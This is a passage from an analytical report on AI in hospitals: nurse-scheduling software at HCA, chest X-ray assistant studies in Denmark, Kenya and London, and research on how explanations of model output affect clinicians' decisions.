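The AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) on November 16. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, reviewed industry and news sources, and refined an inventory of hospital AI tools with feedback from a workshop. They then examined three products in depth, including Timpani.

The report opens with Susan, a fictional nurse whose day combines the experiences of real ones. She arrives for a 7 p.m. shift that she had asked not to work, after spending the week looking for somebody with the power to override the scheduling software. If this part of her story comes from an HCA nurse, it would seem to conflict with HCA's account that a manager reviews every schedule, though the nurse may have needed the change after that review. Readers can't check which explanation is right because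 the report doesn't separate the real nurses' experiences.

Focus groups are good for finding out how a tool goes wrong, including problems that a company would not think to measure, but they cannot show how common those problems are. Some of the nurses may have had worse schedules before Timpani, and colleagues who gained from the change had less reason to speak up.

The institute is open about its position. Wells and Park call the spread of AI in health care "rapid, haphazard, and seemingly covert" and describe "AI" as a marketing term. An earlier article by Wells, *Expanding our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* (2026), calls the industry "ground zero for AI companies and the rollout of their products". These statements are a reason to read the report as a case for one side, much like HCA's articles, but not to disbelieve the nurses. Wells and Park at least explain where their material came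 from.

### How many patients each nurse should have

The argument over preferences is about which nurses work on a given night, and the argument over staffing is about how many. In this invented example, a unit expects 24 patients, and the hospital must choose how many to give each nurse.

| | Four patients per nurse | Six patients per nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses scheduled | 6 | 4 |
| Patients per nurse if 24 come | 4 | 6 |
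| Patients per nurse if 30 come | 5 | 7.5 |

Machine learning can improve the estimate of 24. Software could meet every nurse's request and balance every shift perfectly with either four nurses or six. The choice between them depends on what an extra nurse costs and how much safer the patients would be, so it is up to hospital management unless a law or union contract limits it.

A nurse might also judge that tonight's 24 patients are unusually ill and need more care than the forecast assumes. HCA's data scientists are trying to predict how intense the work will be, which could reduce this problem. The union complains that such technology replaces clinical judgment about how many nurses a shift needs. A fair test of that complaint would be whether the nurse in charge can call in a fifth nurse without permission from somebody who has not seen the patients.

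The accusation that HCA wants to cut staff predates the argument about Timpani, or is at least separate from it. In testimony to a US Senate committee, an HCA nurse named Drummond said that management deliberately kept the hospital short of staff and that patients had died without the care they needed. If management's decisions are the cause of short staffing, removing Timpani would not change them. Showing that Timpani made staffing worse would require comparing the number of patients per nurse on the same units before and after its launch. Neither HCA's articles nor the union's statements include that comparison.

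The two sides also disagree about whether there are enough nurses to hire. HCA says an industry-wide shortage was one reason for developing Timpani, and Schlosser says the software takes "whoever the team is you have on this unit" and deploys them well. Wells and Park reply that there is no shortage of nurses. The union wants HCA to hire more of them and improve conditions, and it points to the company's profit of $6.8 billion in 2025. Spreading the existing nurses efficiently is the best HCA can do for patients if it really cannot find more, but if it could find and afford more, Timpani is optimising within the staffing level that the nurses most want to change.

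Managers and nurses have a similar conflict over how predictable schedules should be. A hospital cannot control how many patients arrive, so managers value a schedule they can adjust quickly. HCA has planned to add generative AI that would help with last-minute changes and notify nurses by text message. This could make it easier for managers to fill gaps in a shift, but nurses may get messages from work on their days off.

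### Advice, purchasing and bargaining

The day after Twenter's article appeared, the same publication ran *The new voice in health system AI decisions* (Diaz, 2026), which reported that workers at Kaiser Permanente, HCA and the Mayo Clinic were shaping AI investments and the design of tools. Both articles can be right, because the staff a company consults are seldom the ones who complain.

HCA consults staff mainly through three "innovation hubs", working hospitals where its engineers put on scrubs and shadow doctors and nurses. Schlosser told KFF that too many hospitals had imposed technology on staff and that HCA wanted to do the opposite. He called Timpani "a great piece of software" but also "a little bit of a cautionary tale".

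He was more enthusiastic about a tool that summarises patients' records for handovers between nurses. It was nurses who brought the problem to HCA. They marked errors in the summaries over dozens of rounds, and a trial at eight hospitals produced about 7,000 comments. Schlosser says reports of handover-related safety problems have fallen by 80%, although staff may also have become less likely to report near misses. The nurses chose the tool's goal as well as its layout. This was easier than it would be with staffing, because a good summary helps the nurse, the manager and the patient.

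A role in purchasing can give staff more power than a role in design, because people who review an investment may be able to stop it. How much more depends on whether they can vote or only advise. A nurse with one vote on a committee of managers might be able to propose a limit on consecutive shifts but would struggle to get it approved.

The American Nurses Enterprise, the umbrella organisation of the American Nurses Association, wants nurses to help develop and govern AI. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), its chief nursing officer, Brad Goettl, said that developers may give nurses tools that add to their work without solving their problem. He noted that some AI companies employ doctors but no nurses. He also said a project needs both nurses who specialise in computer systems and nurses who work at the bedside. A hospital that redesigns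 emergency triage, for example, should include a triage nurse. Governance could extend to deciding what a tool is for, but a professional body can only recommend this to hospitals.

An American union contract could bind the employer, as the Norwegian technology agreements of the 1970s did. If it limited consecutive shifts or patients per nurse, the union could enforce that limit, and Timpani would have to treat it as a fixed rule even if its designers disagreed. In 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals approved three-year contracts. Their union, National Nurses United, says the contracts improved staffing practices (*Nurses at 17 HCA facilities in six states ratify new union contracts*). They should come up for renewal in 2027.

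Bargaining has limits, though. National Nurses United's affiliate represents more than 10,000 nurses at 19 HCA hospitals, about a tenth of the company's total. Contracts are also renewed only every few years, and a hospital can introduce several tools between renewals. At Montefiore, a New York hospital where nurses had recently been on strike, 12 nurses who reviewed insurance cases had to start using an AI tool and lost those jobs a few months later. They believe the tool replaced them, according to The Real News Network's *New York City nurses say AI is replacing them*.

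Kaiser's staff use more than one of these routes. Its workers help to shape AI investments, but its nurses still raised the issue of AI being used to monitor their work before contract talks in 2026, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026). Kaiser replied that it does not judge call-centre staff by their average call length and that people review its tools' output. A contract could make these assurances binding.

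Many American unions ask for workers to be involved when employers introduce AI. National Nurses United is more adversarial, though it accepts that AI might help its members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The nurses union breaking ranks to fight AI in hospitals*. It wants hospitals to cut all ties with Palantir, partly because of the company's work for immigration authorities. It organised protests in eight places on August 27, as announced in its *NNU nurses to participate in nationwide protests against Palantir*. Changing the scheduling rules could not meet the union's demand, and HCA could meet it fully by moving Timpani to another supplier without reducing the number of patients each nurse has.

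## Chest X-ray tools in Denmark, Kenya and England

Researchers on a project in Denmark and Kenya concluded that each hospital or clinic should be able to adjust their assistant for reading chest X-rays, because radiologists (doctors who interpret medical images) needed different things from it. By contrast, HCA runs the same scheduling software at most of its hospitals.

### A field study at nine sites

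The University of Copenhagen ran the project with Rigshospitalet, a specialised hospital in Copenhagen, and Unumed, a company that sells hospital management software and was to bring the tool to market. They included Kenya because Unumed's business was strongest there. According to the University of Copenhagen's *New AI system will detect critical heart and lung diseases faster*, the budget was 18.9 million Danish kroner and the official title was "Intelligent prioritization and decision support for chest x-ray analysis". The title named the tool's two functions, putting urgent images first and pointing out signs of disease.

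For *Towards Clinically Useful AI* (2025), Zając, Andersen and colleagues spent 67 hours between April 2021 and February 2023 with 18 radiologists and four radiographers (the staff who take the X-rays) at four Danish and five Kenyan sites. The work depended more on the type of site than on the country. The specialised hospitals in both countries sorted images into separate lists for fields such as cancer or heart disease, while most of the small hospitals and imaging clinics had a single list for everything. The researchers had expected the work to differ by country, because Denmark has one radiologist for every 12,000 people and Kenya has one for about 265,000.

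Thirteen of the radiologists had tried AI, but only one used it every day. The researchers asked them, while they worked, how AI could help. The head of radiology at a large Kenyan hospital, who had once had a backlog of 500 unread X-rays, wanted AI to pass the normal-looking ones to junior radiologists to confirm and the rest to seniors. This would last only until the backlog was gone, because juniors also need practice on abnormal images. Others wanted AI to find emergencies, measure hearts, compare a new X-ray with old ones, or give a second opinion on difficult cases. Some wanted it to check a finished report against the image and interrupt them only when they seemed to have missed something.

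The partners had settled which data they could use before the fieldwork started, so they could not build everything the radiologists suggested. The prototypes did not include the report check, for example, although it came up again in later sessions. The radiologists could influence how the tool worked, but the grant had already decided much of what it was for. (Checking reports would require software that can read them, and researchers from the same three institutions have since published *Effective Machine Learning Techniques for Non-English Radiology Report Classification*, a study of reports in Danish.)

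### Four settings, and who controls them

The same group then tested its ideas on prototypes. *It depends* (Zając, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) reports 19 sessions with 13 radiologists at two Danish and five Kenyan sites. The first round used drawings of the screen. In the next two rounds, radiologists read real, anonymised X-rays with and without a working model, and changed its settings to suit their practice. When the researchers asked which findings the tool should detect, the radiologists gave the answer that became the paper's title.

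The researchers propose making four parts of the tool adjustable.

| Part | Why one setting does not suit everyone |
|---|---|
| Function | With 100 X-rays waiting, a radiologist wants the urgent ones first. At a quiet imaging clinic, the bigger worry is a small tumour that nobody notices until the patient returns two years later. |
| Findings shown | Senior radiologists lose time on alerts about obvious findings, while juniors may welcome them. |
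| Threshold | Radiologists would accept more false alarms for a collapsed lung than for scarring, which is rarely urgent. |
| Form of the output | A coloured heat map suits a finding spread across the lung, and a box suits a broken rib. |

A settings menu can't resolve every difference. Danish and Kenyan radiologists, for instance, use the words "infiltration" and "consolidation" differently. A clinic could hide a finding whose name it uses in another sense, but to change how the model applies the word, somebody would have to relabel the training images.

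For all four parts, Zając and colleagues recommend letting the user choose, which is unsurprising, since every participant was a radiologist. One of them, who had also worked in senior administration, expected managers of private hospitals in Kenya to insist on a threshold that caught everything, because those hospitals face more lawsuits than public ones. This "would irritate some radiologists", the doctor said. The same doctor would still let each radiologist set the threshold, because their abilities differ.

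An adjustable threshold moves this disagreement from the developer to the hospital without settling it. The outcome then depends on who has permission to change the setting. This is still an improvement, because staff there can see the effects on their own patients and change their minds. But if each radiologist chooses a threshold alone, a patient's chance of being flagged will depend on who is on duty. A department could avoid the worst of this by agreeing on a threshold for life-threatening findings and letting individual radiologists set the others.

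If a vendor charges for each image, a poor hospital may also have to choose which X-rays the AI reads.

Radiologists also found it hard to choose a good threshold. One junior called the numbers "a bit arbitrary" because their effect was impossible to foresee. The third prototype added an estimate of false alarms, but radiologists still struggled to imagine what that would mean in a day's work. Duke's kidney team had partly solved a similar problem with charts showing how many patients at each score had become ill. The Danish and Kenyan radiologists wanted to try a setting on real cases and see what it missed, which a silent period would allow.

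One radiologist at a busy Kenyan hospital thought a lower threshold would help on Fridays, so that no critical X-ray waited over the weekend. This could work if the tool only reorders the queue, because a false alarm then only moves other patients back in line. It stops working if the tool flags too many X-rays. At one Kenyan hospital in the field study, the computer system marked every X-ray as urgent, so radiologists ignored the mark.

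### The same score in two places

A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. It can kill within hours, and nearly all the radiologists considered it an emergency. In this invented example, the tool gives two X-rays a pneumothorax score of 0.6 and flags both because the threshold is 0.5. One comes from a large hospital's ward for patients recovering from chest surgery, and the other from a rural clinic without a radiologist. In both places, the tool flags 90% of X-rays that show a pneumothorax and 5% of those that don't.

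| Per 1,000 X-rays | Surgical ward | Rural clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a pneumothorax | 200 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 180 | 18 |
| False flags | 40 | 49 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 82% | 27% |

The flag is much more likely to be right on the surgical ward, but it is less useful there. The surgeons expect some air after an operation, the patient may already have a chest drain, and the X-ray may only be a check that the lung is recovering. A specialist who reads such images in Denmark told the researchers, "We can easily see a pneumothorax." In the earlier formula, the benefit of a correct flag, *b*, is close to zero, so the best threshold, *c* / (*b* + *c*), is close to 1. The hospital could reasonably turn this finding off for these patients, or ask for a tool that reports only a new or growing pneumothorax. Radiologists asked for that kind of comparison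 over time, but the prototype had no access to patients' histories.

At the clinic, nobody else may notice the collapsed lung, so *b* is very large. A false flag also does more harm there, because it could send a healthy patient on a long journey to hospital or lead to an unnecessary needle in the chest. A radiologist who reads images remotely for Kenyan clinics said that the most isolated ones have no doctors, only nurses and clinical officers (health workers trained to diagnose and treat common conditions). These staff rely heavily on the radiologist's report. If the radiologist reports pneumonia, a child will get antibiotics even without symptoms. This radiologist therefore writes down what to check before acting, and the tool's message could include such checks too.

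The clinic could set a low threshold and send every flagged image to the front of the remote radiologist's queue. The 49 false flags would take the radiologist one or two minutes each, or 50 to 100 minutes for every 1,000 X-rays, which seems worthwhile to find 18 collapsed lungs sooner. But if no radiologist is available at night, the nurse has only a warning that is wrong about three times in four.

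Someone with more training might also miss the error. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors at different levels of expertise were susceptible to wrong advice about chest X-rays.

The study's only information about the remote clinics is that radiologist's description, because all nine sites had at least one radiologist. The tool was also meant for radiologists, partly because Danish law allows only them to report on chest X-rays. The recommendation to let users choose the threshold therefore fits the surgical ward much better than the clinic, where the user would be a nurse with little basis for choosing it. The remote radiologist seems better placed to set it, after asking the clinic how far away the nearest hospital is.

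The example assumes the same error rates in both places, but a real tool's error rates may differ between them. *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-Ray*, a news report by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), describes a Danish study of elderly patients with complicated X-rays. When AI tools reported airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, they were right only 40% to 50% of the time. Another Danish study, described in RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, suggests that AI may do especially well with outpatients, most of whom have normal X-rays.

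### Feeding tubes at a London hospital

A nasogastric tube carries food or medicine through the nose to the stomach. If it goes into a lung and nobody notices, feeding the patient through it can be fatal. England's National Health Service classes this as a "never event", meaning a serious incident that existing safeguards should always prevent.

Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, studied how AI might help at University College London Hospitals. The team included Microsoft researchers and hospital staff. The lead researcher shadowed a junior doctor for four shifts in intensive care and interviewed 15 staff. She asked them about five possible tools: an alert for a misplaced tube, a queue that put X-rays showing one first, a check on the human reader's conclusion, an outline of the tube drawn on the X-ray,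 and an automatic report.

The usual first test is to draw fluid from the tube and measure its acidity. In intensive care this works for only 8% to 10% of patients, because many take medicines that reduce stomach acid. So a doctor orders an X-ray and pages a radiographer, who brings a mobile machine to the bed and later plugs it into the hospital network to upload the image. The official report can take more than a week, so intensive care doctors read the image themselves and fill in a short checklist. One doctor audited the checklists and found that only 83% were complete.

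| Staff interviewed | Their part in the work | What they wanted from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Six intensive care doctors | Order and read the X-ray, and record whether feeding is safe | An early warning of a misplaced tube, and a second check when no senior colleague is free |
| Four intensive care nurses | Insert the tube, remind doctors about the X-ray and start feeding | Little reported, though two raised the question of how often AI would fail |
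| Two stroke doctors | Work on wards where junior doctors may not read these X-rays and wait for a senior or the official report | Urgent images moved up the reporting queue |
| Three reporting radiographers | Write official reports, often days later | The most urgent image next on their list, without an interruption |

People in the same profession also disagreed. One intensive care doctor would happily have handed over the whole task, which she said would save her 50 minutes a day. Another said that with his licence at stake he would look at every X-ray anyway, so he doubted that an automatic report would save much time. A radiographer said that UK radiation law did not allow fully automatic reports. AI could move an image up the queue, but a person would still have to report on every image.

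The researchers had assumed that radiologists would be the main users, but radiologists hardly took part in these checks in intensive care. The researchers had also concentrated on reading the image, which suits developers because hospitals have large collections of X-rays with written reports. But experienced doctors described this as one of the easiest X-ray checks. When asked what went wrong, staff talked mostly about delay. Doctors waited for someone to return a page, one radiographer might be covering the whole hospital at night, and requests made near the end of a shift tended to wait for the next shift.

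Faster reading would remove little of this delay, as an invented night shift illustrates. A nurse inserts a tube at 22:00 and a doctor orders the X-ray at 23:00. The radiographer takes it at 00:30 and uploads it at 01:15. The doctor reads it at 02:00 and feeding starts at 02:30. A program that reads the image at upload could save at most 45 minutes out of four and a half hours, and only if the doctor was free to respond. If the program only warns about misplaced tubes, it would save no time for the great majority of patients, whose tubes are in the right place and who are waiting to be fed.

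Staff still preferred the tools that would prevent harm. They estimated that a tube went into a lung about twice in six weeks in intensive care, and that somebody almost always noticed before feeding began. The obvious risk is that a tired junior doctor working alone at night misses a misplaced tube, and an error check could help there. Reading the X-rays may also be harder than the experienced doctors think. Thieme and colleagues cite an earlier test in which five clinicians made the right feeding decision for 69% of X-rays on their own and 78% with AI. Those X-rays may have been harder than usual, but doctors who never learn of their mistakes tend to overrate themselves.

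All five proposed tools worked on X-rays or X-ray reports, so the interviews could show which tool staff liked best, but not whether they would have chosen to start with X-rays. One junior doctor said he really wanted AI to reduce the time he spent on the phone waiting for calls and reports. Part of the delay might be reduced without AI. Imaging radiographers often spot a misplaced tube as soon as they take the X-ray, but they are not allowed to formally declare a tube safe. A national project was planning to train all imaging radiographers in England to make that decision.

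### What local adjustment costs

Even within this hospital, two departments would need different tools, and somebody has to test each one. Intensive care doctors could act on an alert straight away, while the stroke wards would benefit more from a reordered queue. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* also cites Zech and colleagues' finding that pneumonia models performed differently on data from different hospitals. One existing feeding-tube model did worse when the X-rays came from another manufacturer's machine or another department.

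Testing at a small site is slow. A site needs roughly 35 true cases to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within ten percentage points either way. At the rural clinic in the example, where 2% of X-rays show a pneumothorax, finding that many cases takes 1,750 X-rays, or about three months' work at 20 a day. An expert then has to read them all, and the clinic doesn't have one. Testing a new threshold takes less work than testing a new finding or a new machine, because staff can apply it to scores the tool has already stored.

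Adjustment also complicates regulation. Regulators limit how far anyone may change an approved device, so a manufacturer would probably have to show that every permitted setting is safe. Hospitals would also take on more responsibility. EMJ's *Ethical AI in Radiology Performance People and Post market Responsibility* (2026), a report from a European radiology congress, says hospitals "must also take an active role" in ensuring safe use. If a department raises a threshold and the tool then fails to flag a tumour, the manufacturer can reasonably blame the department's decision.

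Different thresholds also make results harder to compare. Two hospitals that report sensitivities of 90% and 70% may be using the same model. If a radiologist lowers the threshold every Friday, even one hospital's figures will change from day to day. Recording the settings with each result would help. Comparable results matter most for rare harms such as feeding into a lung, because one hospital sees too few cases to tell whether a tool prevents them and would have to pool its data with others.

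Neither project is known to have put its tool into routine use by late 2026. The University of Copenhagen's *Unumed lends doctors a helping hand* (February 2024) still described the X-ray assistant as a prototype, and the London team had not built a tool when it reported its interviews. Their proposals therefore rest on what staff said they would want, which may change once staff work with the alerts.

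Other chest X-ray tools have gone further. The company Bering has obtained the marking it needs to sell a feeding-tube checker in Britain. *Routine Usage of AI-based Chest X-ray Reading Support* (2022), co-written by employees of the manufacturer, Siemens Healthineers, describes a product that looks for five findings and analysed 1,400 images in a month for ten institutions. A tool with a short, fixed list of findings is easier to test and approve than one that every site can rearrange, which may be one reason products like this reached hospitals first.

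## Explanations: what developers and clinicians want a model to show

The radiologists in Denmark and Kenya could ask for a box or heat map on the X-ray to show what their assistant had found. A risk score based on dozens of measurements can't be explained by marking a spot on an image, so developers need another way to show why it is high. Methods for doing this are called explainable AI. Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians’ needs and developers’ goals*, followed a hospital team in Zurich designing such explanations and found that developers and clinicians wanted them for different reasons.

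### A risk score in Zurich

The tool was for patients in a 12-bed intensive care unit at University Hospital Zurich who had bled around the brain from a burst artery. In the days after such a bleed, delayed cerebral ischaemia can occur, in which part of the brain loses its blood supply. The tool estimated each patient's risk of this complication over the next 48 hours. A doctor who saw a high score would have minutes to judge whether it made sense and whether to order a scan or start treatment.

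The work ran from October 2020 to December 2021. The researchers first surveyed 95 doctors and nurses, then held a focus group with three clinicians and three developers. They interviewed four people about explanations in general and asked seven clinicians to think aloud while looking at a prototype. They used the answers to revise the design as they went.

At most 17 people discussed the design with Bienefeld and colleagues, and the whole project had four developers. Their paper describes this as co-design by 112 developers and clinicians, which overstates how involved most of them were. That figure adds up the people at each stage, and 95 of them only answered the survey.

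Clinicians rated their intention to use the tool at 6.4 out of 7 on average. They agreed with the developers that explanations were important, but the two groups disagreed when they looked at an explanation.

The prototype showed a patient with a risk score of 0.8, roughly the average of two models' scores. One model gave 0.91 based on facts known at admission, such as the severity of the bleed, and the other gave 0.72 based on blood tests that staff repeated during the stay. To explain the score, the developers displayed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs.

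In a simplified example, a model gives the average patient a risk of 0.5. Knowing only that the bleed was severe raises the risk to 0.7. Knowing only that the white blood cell count was high leaves it at 0.5, but knowing both raises it to 0.8. Severity therefore adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, and its Shapley value is the average, 0.25. The white cell count adds 0 if it comes first and 0.1 if it comes second, which averages 0.05. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.5 to 0.8.

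### The same 0.8 from both sides

The developers believed that clinicians had to understand what the model was doing, and they thought the Shapley values explained the score of 0.8. A senior doctor did not find the breakdown by blood test useful, saying, "I am not a mathematician." The doctor wanted to know whether the score was clinically plausible. That meant knowing whether staff had done a scan on the earlier day when the score was high, whether the patient had then developed the complication, and whether a drug that lowers pressure in the skull would bring the score down.

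The two groups also differed in how they judged a patient's condition. Developers relied on the data, because the model had selected the factors that predicted best. Clinicians treated the 0.8 as one piece of evidence and went to examine the patient. They might find that the patient could no longer move an arm, which could matter a great deal but wasn't recorded in the tool. One junior doctor suggested adding a field where staff could enter such findings.

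The third difference was over patterns that nobody knew about, which developers hoped the model would find. Clinicians trusted the part of the 0.8 score that came from the severity of the bleed, because earlier research had linked severity to the complication. But a high white cell count had also raised the score, and a junior doctor wondered whether this was "a random correlation". Another doctor found unfamiliar signals hard to trust but pointed out that a correct one would be a discovery.

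The junior doctor's suspicion was reasonable. The developers had started with 60 factors and the records of only 143 patients. Even if none of those factors were linked to the complication, about three would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance.

But if clinicians insist on familiar signals, a warning may only confirm what they can already see and come too late to help. Bienefeld and colleagues cite a sepsis tool that alerted staff only after patients had symptoms, because clinicians did not trust earlier alerts.

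The senior doctor's question about the drug shows how a more clinical display could mislead. The model had learned correlations, not causes. If doctors could type in a better result for creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, the score would fall, but treating the kidneys might not help the brain. The developers had good reason to be wary of giving clinicians everything they asked for.

### Checking the data together

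A team at a British teaching hospital made its model more transparent to clinicians by involving them in the work on the data. The model was meant to search hospital records for people with a rare disease that raises pressure in the lung arteries. Nearly half of patients with this kind of condition wait more than a year for a diagnosis.

A data scientist, a clinician and a biomedical scientist began by checking the diagnostic labels. In the hospital's own records, a group of specialists had agreed on each diagnosis. Other hospitals had their own habits for entering diagnostic codes, so the clinician spent a long time comparing codes between data sets.

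An early version of the model was suspiciously accurate. The data scientist went to the hospital and said, "the model's really good, we're really worried!" The clinician thought the likely cause was that doctors often enter the code for the disease just before they refer a patient to a specialist. A model that uses this code will find patients whose doctors have already worked out what is wrong. The team had to decide how long before the diagnosis the model's data should stop. Including data up to the day before would make the prediction easy but useless, while data that stopped many years earlier might contain no trace of the disease.

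This is better evidence for collaboration than agreement about a screen would be, because it exposed a fault that could have made the tool worthless. But the openness was rather one-sided. The data scientist hid the accuracy figure from the clinician so that a more realistic model would not disappoint later. Developers from a partner company also asked the clinician many questions about the disease without saying why, apparently to avoid biasing the answers.

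The clinician came to know the data and its faults well, but a doctor at another hospital who receives the finished tool will not have that knowledge. The account also comes entirely from interviews with these three people in 2019, before anyone had validated the model.

### Six workshops in Geneva

In *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*, Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) asked a much broader group at Geneva University Hospitals what AI should disclose. They chose 31 volunteers, including 11 health professionals, four software developers, six patients, carers or parents, and three medical students. Between 20 and 29 people attended each one-hour workshop.

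| Workshop | What participants did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrote their hopes, worries and ideas about AI on sticky notes | 275 statements |
| 2 | Sorted 26 possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory | 18 kept |
| 3 | Rated the least transparency they would accept for five uses of AI | Higher demands for uses closer to treatment |
| 4 | Rated the same uses again after a briefing on how explanation methods work | Almost no change |
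| 5 | Put questions to lawyers about liability, consent and secrecy | Legal points to build into the proposals |
| 6 | Voted on concrete proposals | 79 of 151 accepted as they stood |

The most popular requirement in the second workshop was that people could ask for a human to review an automated decision, which 84% called essential. Stating the model's confidence, giving the main factors behind a result and documenting the training data were each considered essential by 68%. Only 24% thought it essential to describe how the model works in general. Human review is not an explanation, so a hospital could offer it with any model, however opaque, but it would have to pay for the reviewers' time.

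Participants wanted more transparency when AI had a larger role in care. On average, the minimum they wanted was 6.5 out of 10 for a chatbot that informs patients and 7.7 for a tool that recommends treatment. Individual answers typically varied by two to four points, so the trend is only suggestive. A briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do changed the average for each use by no more than 0.25 points, although a longer course might have had more effect.

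Participants did not accept 72 of the proposals outright. They marked 44 for discussion, sent 26 back for more work and rejected two. One of the rejected proposals was to record in a patient's prescription or care plan that AI had been involved.

The method was less bottom-up than its description suggests. The 26 possible requirements came from the EU's AI Act, a Swiss government standard and an American transparency index. The researchers added data confidentiality and patient consent because participants kept raising them, and the list then had 20 requirements. The researchers also wrote 147 of the 151 proposals. By the last workshop, the process was closer to consultation than co-design, though participants could still suggest changes.

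### Dutch interviews analysed twice

Between August and November 2024, researchers in the Netherlands interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts who developed, evaluated or introduced AI in health care. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels (2026) analysed what information each group thought clinicians needed. The groups agreed on much of this, and most people in both wanted clinicians to be able to compare their patient with the patients in the training data. Participants also reviewed three standard formats for describing a model, including the Model Facts sheet from Duke, and found none of them sufficient by itself.

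The second analysis puts more emphasis on the differences. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, question the first study's assumption that better information would lead to safe and appropriate use. They argue that which information is useful depends on a person's job. AI experts concentrated on performance measures, while clinicians wanted to know what to do with a result and how much weight to give it. One expert said that doctors know little about AUROC beyond the fact that higher is better and 0.5 means guessing.

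Both analyses use the same transcripts, so the size of the gap depends partly on what the researchers were looking for. The second analysis is probably right that a longer fact sheet won't settle the matter. It is less convincing as a general picture of the two professions, because only eight of the 26 invited clinicians took part, and they may have been unusually interested in AI.

Some clinicians had taught themselves how a tool behaved by changing the inputs and watching the output. One would enter an age of 70 for a fit 80-year-old to see how a more vigorous patient might respond to treatment. This is a sensible way to learn about a model, but it is risky to base treatment on the result. If doctors had mostly given the treatment to fit 80-year-olds in the past, the model's prediction for age 80 already reflects their fitness, and entering 70 would count it twice.

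Most of the clinicians said they could not assess a model themselves and had to trust developers or their hospital's review boards. One wanted rules like those for medicines, with a series of trials before anyone relies on a tool. Such trials would provide evidence of whether the tool works, which an explanation of a single score cannot do.

### Whether talking narrows the gap

All of these researchers recommend that developers and clinicians collaborate closely, but none of them compared a project that did so with one that did not. In Zurich, Bienefeld and colleagues learned what the two sides disagreed about through more than a year of exchanges. They recommend ways to reduce the differences, but do not report a later version of the screen that satisfied both sides. The Geneva team pooled everyone's votes, so its results cannot show whether the four software developers and the clinicians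 moved closer together. The Dutch researchers interviewed people separately. The British team comes closest to showing that collaboration helps, because its conversations changed the model, but it had no dispute about what to display.

In a proper test, researchers would ask developers and clinicians separately what they would put on the screen, before and after they worked together, and ask the same of teams whose developers and clinicians worked apart.

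The two groups may not need to agree. Shapley values can help developers find faults, such as a diagnostic code that reveals the outcome the model is supposed to predict. Clinicians may need something else, and a team could build a separate screen for each group. Clinicians' needs may also change with time. Rahman (2026) found that explanations matter for clinicians' initial trust in a tool but become less important as clinicians gain experience with it.

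Clinicians disagree about how much explanation they need. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a review of interview studies and similar research, reports that they want explanations most when the AI contradicts their judgment. Some think the demand for explanations is excessive, because doctors can't always explain their own diagnoses. Duke's clinical leaders chose to do without explanations for Sepsis Watch. If the doctor entered a judgment first, as in the safeguard Kellogg mentions, a tool could show an explanation only when it disagreed.

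### What a display does to decisions

The four projects recorded what people said they wanted, intended or would accept. None measured whether a display improved clinicians' decisions, and people can agree on a display that makes their decisions worse.

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) compared three ways of showing clinicians a tool's results: alone, with Shapley values calculated by SHAP, a common method, or with an added clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation, though this is useful only when the advice is correct. They also rated that version the easiest to use, at 73 out of 100 compared with 60 for the results alone. The doctors in Zurich were therefore not unusual in wanting a clinical explanation.

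Suppose a tool advises on a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to order a scan, and is right for 80 patients out of 100. With a persuasive display, doctors follow 76 of the 80 correct recommendations and 16 of the 20 wrong ones. They accept the advice 92% of the time and make the right decision for 80 patients. With a plainer display, they follow 72 of the correct recommendations and 6 of the wrong ones. Acceptance falls to 78%, but they make the right decision for 86 patients.

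Trust, as a measure, has the same weakness. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* cites a review of ten studies. In five, explanations increased clinicians' trust; in three, they had no significant effect; and in two, they could either raise or lower it.

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) measured radiologists' decisions. In the study, 101 American radiologists each received 20 cases with scans and short descriptions. One group worked alone, and the others got advice in one of three formats from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

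| Format of the advice | How often GPT-4 was right | Radiologists' gain over working alone | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning produced a statistically significant gain. The ranked list did worst, though clinicians designing a display might well have chosen it because it follows the way doctors normally reason.

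Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned this way. The advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this. But when they kept only the cases where GPT-4's advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three, the explanations made no significant difference. This comparison left out the cases where the advice mattered most.

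An experiment led by Orson Xu of Columbia University points the other way. It tested 153 primary care doctors and 623 members of the public on images of skin conditions. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the doctors' accuracy improved by 25.8% with the prediction alone and 17.7% with a written explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* therefore slightly overstates the result when it says the doctors did best with a prediction and no explanation. The explanations did make doctors' confidence a better guide to whether they were right.

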